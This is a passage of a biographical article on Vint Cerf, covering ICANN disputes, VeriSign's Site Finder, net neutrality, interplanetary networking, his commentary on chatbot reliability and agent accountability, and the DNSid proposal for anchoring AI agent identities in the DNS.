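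Auerbach had sued ICANN because it wouldn't let him see its corporate records unless he first agreed to its confidentiality conditions. A California judge ruled for him in July 2002.

The board was right that the 2000 election was easy to manipulate, but this was less of a reason to abolish elections altogether, since the board never tried Bildt's plan, which dealt with part of the problem. Abolition also removed two of the directors most critical of ICANN, which made the board's motives look worse. Cerf had only one vote, but he led the board. ICANN partly reversed the decision in 2010, after he had left, by giving the groups that represent users one voting seat.

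### Site Finder

When someone mistypes a domain name and nobody has registered the misspelling, the registry's servers normally reply that the name does not exist. On September 15, 2003, VeriSign changed this for every unregistered name ending in .com or .net. Its servers began returning the address of a VeriSign computer, so people using a web browser landed on Site Finder, a page with suggestions and paid links.

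VeriSign said the page helped people who had mistyped an address, and that a search page was more useful than an error message. It also argued that the DNS standards allowed this kind of catch-all entry, that a few smaller registries already used one, and that its contract did not require it to get ICANN's permission for a new service.

The change caused problems because many programs other than web browsers use the DNS. Some spam filters rejected mail from domains that didn't exist, but this check no longer worked for .com because every .com domain now seemed to exist. Email to a mistyped address went to VeriSign's computer before it bounced. Network operators were angry that VeriSign had given them no warning, and some installed software to block the change. They also objected that VeriSign was using its position as the only registry for .com to collect advertising money from people's mistakes.

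ICANN asked VeriSign on September 19 to suspend the service, and VeriSign refused. On October 3 ICANN demanded that it stop by the next day or face action under its contracts. VeriSign shut Site Finder down on October 4. ICANN's security committee, chaired by Steve Crocker, later concluded that VeriSign had disrupted services that relied on the old behavior and should have consulted people first.

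VeriSign sued in February 2004, accusing ICANN of acting as a regulator and blocking competition. A federal judge dismissed the antitrust claims that August, but the two sides kept fighting over the contract until they settled. The ICANN board approved the settlement in February 2006 by nine votes to five. The settlement dealt with the original problem by setting up a procedure for reviewing new registry services in advance. It also let VeriSign keep .com until 2012, with a strong expectation of renewal, and raise its price by up to 7 percent in four of those years.

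ICANN therefore won on Site Finder, and VeriSign got very good terms for its main business. Critics complained that nobody else had been able to bid for .com. According to his vita, Cerf joined a VeriSign technical advisory board in March 2008, four months after he left ICANN. There is no sign that this influenced any decision he made as chairman, but a longer gap would have looked better.

### Chief internet evangelist

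Google hired Cerf in the autumn of 2005 as vice president and "chief internet evangelist". BetaNews' *Internet Founding Father Joins Google* reported that he would build out the company's network infrastructure and help develop its applications. His vita describes a looser role, in which he encouraged people inside Google to develop internet applications, passed along product ideas, and served as a public face for the company. It lists about 1,000 speaking engagements from 1995 to 2006, after which he stopped counting.

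Much of the work was persuasion, such as promoting IPv6, the version of IP with longer addresses. From 2013 to 2016 he chaired the organization that distributes IP addresses in North America, which ran out of the older, shorter addresses in 2015. He also campaigned for ways to keep old digital files readable. He told Tomé that people in the 22nd century "won't know what happened in the 21st" because the records will have vanished or become impossible to interpret.

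His most political task was arguing for network neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not favor some websites over others or charge them for access to its customers. He testified in favor of it before the Senate Commerce Committee on February 7, 2006. He said that nearly half of American consumers had no real choice of broadband provider, so they couldn't switch if their provider restricted what they could reach.

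Ed Whitacre, the head of AT&T, had complained that companies like Google were using his network for free. In an interview, *Cerf, Part 1* (Battelle, 2006), Cerf replied that Google paid a great deal for its connections and its own long-distance network. He added that broadband customers had paid for access to the whole internet, so a provider that blocked sites until the sites paid would fail to deliver what it had sold. He pointed out that Yahoo, Amazon, eBay and Google had all started without asking an internet provider for permission.

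Google was protecting its own profits, since it would have been among the first companies the providers charged. But it could have afforded the fees much more easily than a new competitor could, so Cerf's point about permission holds despite Google's financial interest. His position was also close to his design of the 1970s, in which gateways pass packets on regardless of their contents. Google's commitment to neutrality was less steady, and in 2010 it joined Verizon in proposing to exempt wireless networks from most neutrality rules.

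The providers also had a reasonable argument that they needed money to build faster networks. Congress did not pass a net neutrality law in 2006. Federal regulators later adopted rules, repealed them and restored them, and a court struck them down in January 2025.

From July 2012 to June 2014 Cerf was also president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that gives the Turing Award. During his term the society began letting authors pay to make their articles free to read. He also wrote a regular column for its magazine.

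Cerf retired from Google in July 2026. Berkeley computer scientist Dave Patterson announced the news while introducing him at a conference, and the audience gave Cerf a standing ovation, according to CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google*.

### An internet between planets

Since 1998 Cerf has also worked with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on a network for spacecraft. TCP is poorly suited to such a network. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so the three messages that open a TCP connection could take over an hour. Planets also rotate and block the signal, sometimes for hours. An ordinary gateway soon discards a packet it cannot forward, and the sender on Earth would learn of the loss much later.

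Cerf helped lead the development of delay- and disruption-tolerant networking, as ISS National Lab's *Interplanetary Internet* describes. It groups data into "bundles", and each computer along the route stores a bundle until it can reach the next computer, even if that takes hours. The whole path never has to be open at once. If a relay orbiting Mars loses contact with Earth, it can hold a rover's data and send it later, so the rover does not have to resend it.

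NASA was testing the method with Cerf's help in 2016 (Kinney, *NASA and Google scientist test resilient space internet*, 2016) and installed it on the International Space Station that June. Cerf was still working on it with NASA engineers in 2025, when he co-wrote *Building the Solar System Internet using Disruption Tolerant Networking* with three others (Wyatt, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025).

Cerf became president of IPN Group in 2000 to sell interplanetary networking technology, but by 2018 he described the company as essentially dormant because the work was still too experimental. He is now helping to start another company, Tolero, to build software for an internet between planets. The technology is much more advanced than it was in 2000, but Tolero will still need enough customers with spacecraft to connect.

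## How he came to comment on AI, 1972–2026

Cerf spent his career on networks and does not call himself an AI expert. Most of what he says about AI concerns programs that act for people over a network. He wrote his first publication on a related subject as a joke.

### Two chatbots on the ARPANET

On September 18, 1972, a month before the Washington demonstration, two chatbots conversed over the ARPANET. PARRY, written by the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, imitated a paranoid patient. DOCTOR, a version of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the patient's statements into questions. PARRY ran at Stanford's AI laboratory and DOCTOR at BBN, and the UCLA group connected to both from its own computer. Cerf (1973) published the transcript "for your entertainment" as a Request for Comments titled *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*.

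PARRY kept returning to horse races, crooked bookies and the Mafia. DOCTOR replied with stock phrases and sometimes made grammatical mistakes, once asking "Do you wish that you trust I?" Cerf added remarks praising PARRY's patience and wrote "talk about tricky operators" when DOCTOR ended the session by asking for $399.29.

The exchange showed that programs on distant computers could send each other text over a network, but it showed little about AI. The misunderstandings did no harm because the programs could only produce text.

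### Knowbots

At CNRI, Kahn and Cerf proposed a national system of digital libraries in *The Digital Library Project, Volume 1: The World of Knowbots* (1988). A user would give a request to a "Knowbot", a program that could move between computers, search their collections, exchange messages with other Knowbots and bring back what it found. Because some of the material would be under copyright, the system also had to keep accounts of who used what.

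Knowbots sound a lot like AI agents, but they predate large language models by decades, and programmers would have had to write out their behavior. Anyone who lets a visiting program run on their computer needs to know who sent it, a problem that Knowbots raised and agents have brought back.

CNRI built a much more modest program, the Knowbot Information Service, which looked up a person's email address in several directories at once, including MCI Mail's. Web search engines later made traveling programs mostly unnecessary for finding information, because they copied pages into a central index and searched that.

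### Columns on responsibility

Cerf returned to the subject in his column for *Communications of the ACM*, which he began while president of the society. In "What's a Robot?" (2013), he suggested widening the word "robot" to cover software that has effects in the real world, such as programs that trade shares. He wanted people who write such software to feel as responsible for it as people who build machines do for theirs.

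In "Responsible Programming" (2014), Cerf argued that programmers of all software should answer for how reliably their code runs and how well it resists attack. He also wanted better tools to help them find mistakes. In "AI Is Not an Excuse!" (2019), he argued that using machine learning does not release developers from responsibility for their software.

The duty is harder to carry out with machine learning, though. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually trace it to particular lines and correct them. A neural network's behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, so there may be no faulty line to find. In an interview with the University of Virginia, Cerf called these systems "brittle".

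### Warnings about chatbots

In February 2023, Cerf told investors and executives at a conference in Mountain View, California, not to rush into conversational AI just because it was exciting. ChatGPT was less than three months old, and Google, Cerf's employer, had announced its own chatbot, Bard, a week earlier.

CNBC reported two of the faults he had seen. When he asked a chatbot for his biography, it presented false statements as fact. He also asked one to end every sentence with an emoji, and when he pointed out that it hadn't, it apologized but still didn't do it. Such failures were common in early 2023, when fluent text made chatbots seem more dependable than they were, but these examples are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

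By January 2025 Cerf was more worried about what people would let AI systems do. In an essay for the collection *Being Human in 2035*, Cerf (2025) predicted that the systems' ease of use and "superficial appearance of rationality" would lead to unwarranted trust. People value convenience over risk, he wrote, so they would connect unreliable models to important tasks such as financial transactions. If many systems depended on one another, one failure could cause others.

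He expected regulation to follow, as it had with cars, along with liability insurance for AI products by 2035 or sooner. He also saw large benefits, especially in research. One of his examples was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He wrote that its 200 million predicted structures were of proteins that human DNA could produce, but they come from about a million species. This small error doesn't affect his argument, though it reflects his position as an outsider to AI.

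In a 2026 interview, Cerf described asking a model to end every reply with "@". It kept replying that it would, but kept failing to do so. This closely resembles the emoji story, and one person's test of one model is weak evidence either way.

Cerf also dislikes chatbots that say "I". According to InternetUA's *«Батько інтернету» Вінтон Серф* (2026), a Ukrainian report on one of his October interviews, he thinks the word leads people to assume that a machine has human experience and moral limits. He added that a parent can take away a child's phone, but there is no comparable way to discipline an AI. This is only partly right, because developers reward and penalize a model's answers during training, a method he had discussed himself in 2025, though a customer whose agent has wasted their money cannot do the same.

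### Why agents need rules

At a conference on June 30, 2026, Cerf said that natural language alone was too ambiguous for AI agents to work together and predicted that formal protocols would emerge, CircleID reported. An agent that misreads an instruction may spend money on the wrong thing, and Cerf expects this to happen more often when agents instruct other agents.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book "a cheap hotel near the conference next Friday". The agent passes the request to a travel company's agent, which passes it to a hotel's. Each has to decide which Friday, how near and how cheap, but the later agents haven't seen the original conversation. If each hand-off had a 95 percent chance of preserving the meaning, and mistakes were independent, the meaning would survive five hand-offs only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). These figures are invented, but the chance of an error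 does grow with the length of the chain.

TCP can recover lost data because the receiver can tell from the byte numbers that something is missing. If the hotel's agent misreads a date, no data is missing, so nothing prompts it to ask again.

A formal protocol would require the first agent to send a calendar date, a maximum price and a maximum distance, each in a fixed format. The other agents could then reject any message that didn't match the format. In his 2025 essay, Cerf called exchanges between agents "interbot" and pointed to schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things such as events and products, as a starting point.

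A formal protocol would help most with routine transactions, because it covers only what its designers anticipated. Agents that use ordinary language can at least attempt an unusual request and ask each other questions. Even with a protocol, the first agent still has to work out what its user meant. Cerf accepted in the essay that people and language models would continue to misunderstand each other.

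Some bookings will therefore go wrong whatever the agents use. For those cases, according to InternetUA, Cerf wants audit trails that would stand up in court and a person or company that is always legally responsible, so that nobody can blame the software.

Companies have begun work on the common standards. OpenAI (2025) announced it was founding the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic and the payments company Block to oversee shared technical standards for agents. Cerf has joined a project on responsibility.

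### How DNSid works

Identity Digital (2026), a company that runs domain registries, launched DNSid in April through a division called Innovation Labs. The scheme ties each agent to a domain name that belongs to whoever is accountable for it. Naveed Ihsanullah, an engineer at the company, wrote the specification. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, uses a billing agent as his example. For a company called Acme, registration would go roughly like this:

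1. Acme gives the agent a domain name. It can create one under a domain it already owns, such as billing-agent.acme-corp.example, or register a separate domain for the agent.
2. Acme creates two pairs of cryptographic keys, one for itself and one for the agent. The private key in each pair makes signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key. The agent signs its messages with its own key.
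3. Acme publishes a text record in the DNS, at the agent's name with "_dnsid" in front. The record names acme-corp.example as the accountable domain and gives the web addresses of both public keys and of a page showing whether the agent's registration is still active. It also points to a log. Acme signs the record so that others can detect changes to it.
4. Acme enters the registration in the log, which allows additions but no deletions or edits. Both keys sign this first entry. Acme therefore can't claim somebody else's agent, and a stranger's agent can't pass itself off as Acme's.

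Before another company's software deals with the agent, it looks up the record and checks Acme's signature. It then connects to the agent, compares the keys with those in the log, and checks the status page to see whether the registration is active. If the page doesn't respond, the software must not treat the registration as active.

Having two keys limits the damage if one is stolen. Someone who steals the agent's key can impersonate the agent for a while, but can't rewrite the record or stop Acme from revoking the registration. Someone who steals only Acme's key can forge the record but can't answer as the agent.

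The log matters most after Acme retires the agent. The DNS holds only current information, so once Acme deletes the record or gives up the domain, a lookup returns nothing or the details of a new owner. The log still shows which company was accountable, which keys were valid and when. If the agent signs a financial report in March and Acme retires it in April, an auditor in September can check the signature against the key in the log, and the retirement does not make the report invalid. If Acme had instead revoked the agent because its key was stolen, the auditor should distrust anything it signed around the time of the theft.

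All of this depends on somebody keeping the log. Innovation Labs first leaned toward a blockchain, its interim chief told longform.social, but now accepts other tamper-evident logs. Ihsanullah advises companies to keep their own copies as well. He has left some problems for later versions, including how to transfer an agent to another company without breaking its public history. This is a significant gap because companies often buy and sell parts of their business.

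The log records registrations, key changes and retirements, but not what the agent did. DNSid therefore identifies the responsible party, as Cerf wants, but provides only a small part of the audit trail and is not designed to provide the common language. In a dispute over the hotel booking, it could identify the companies behind all three agents, but a court would still need the agents' messages to find out which one got the date wrong.

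### From Innovation Labs to Known

Cerf joined the project's advisory council in July 2026, about a week after he left Google. Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf saw agent identity as the internet's next big architectural problem. This was close to an old concern of his, as he had told the University of Virginia that the hardest thing about the online environment was working out who had done what.

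On September 22, Innovation Labs became an independent company called Known, with Identity Digital as an investor. Known's other advisers include Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. The specification was still an individual draft on December 2, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and the task force had not adopted this one. The June version expires on December 31 unless Ihsanullah replaces it.

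### Objections and replies

Knowing who answers for an agent does not make the agent reliable. An agent with a perfect DNSid record can still misread an instruction, and the record doesn't have to show which model the agent runs on. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares AI agents to human agents such as brokers, who work from incomplete information and may not do what their clients would want.

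Ihsanullah doesn't claim that it does, and leaves monitoring and permissions to other systems. A license plate doesn't make anyone drive well either, but it lets the police find the car's owner, which gives owners a reason to be careful. This is a good argument, but it is weaker if the owner is a shell company with no money or is in another country. Cerf has said that it can be hard to hold someone in another jurisdiction accountable without extradition or other treaties.

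DNSid checks that an agent belongs to whoever controls a domain, but others must judge whether that person is honest. A swindler could register a domain, pass every check and then abandon the name. The log gives some protection because a new identity has a short history. A cautious company could refuse to deal with new identities, but that would also shut out honest newcomers.

Identification creates privacy problems too. DNS lookups can reveal which companies' agents are dealing with each other, and a public log shows when a company adds or retires agents. Ihsanullah recommends encrypted lookups and as little personal information as possible. He also lets owners use domains that don't reveal who they are, so identifying them may take a request to the registrar or a legal order. This protects people with good reasons for anonymity, but someone cheated by an agent may not learn quickly whom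 to sue.

Most individuals would not appear in the records. If a platform runs agents for its users, DNSid treats the platform as the accountable party, and the platform has to work out from its own records which user was involved. That is better for privacy, but it also gives platforms another reason to keep detailed records about their users.

Identity Digital runs 271 domain endings, according to longform.social, and would profit if companies bought names for their agents. Ihsanullah's draft allows free names under a domain that a company already owns, but recommends a separate domain for each agent as the strongest arrangement for accountability and privacy. Separate domains have the technical advantage of keeping agents' identities apart, but they would also give a registry more names to sell. Domain Name Wire (2026) reported that Identity Digital had also applied for trademarks.

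The spin-off helps only somewhat, because Identity Digital still has a stake in Known. The specification is a stronger answer, because anyone can read it and it works with any domain ending, so a company that distrusts Identity Digital can use a domain from someone else. Using the DNS also avoids building a new naming system, and email already uses the DNS in a similar way to help detect forged senders.

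DNSid has competitors with similar interests. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, contributed to the Agent Name Service. Like DNSid, the service uses domain names and a tamper-evident log, but it does more, including helping agents find each other. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argued for the service in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, has announced plans to launch it with support from the internet company Cloudflare. *DNS-AID* (Mozley, 2026) proposes using the DNS to find and connect to an organization's agents.

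Ihsanullah presents DNSid as a layer that these systems can use. This is convincing for DNS-AID, because finding an agent is a different job from establishing who owns it. The Agent Name Service overlaps with DNSid much more, and companies may not want to maintain both.

The US Commerce Department has started an initiative on agent security and identity, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The initiative's standards will be voluntary, so companies will not face a deadline like the one DARPA set for TCP/IP.
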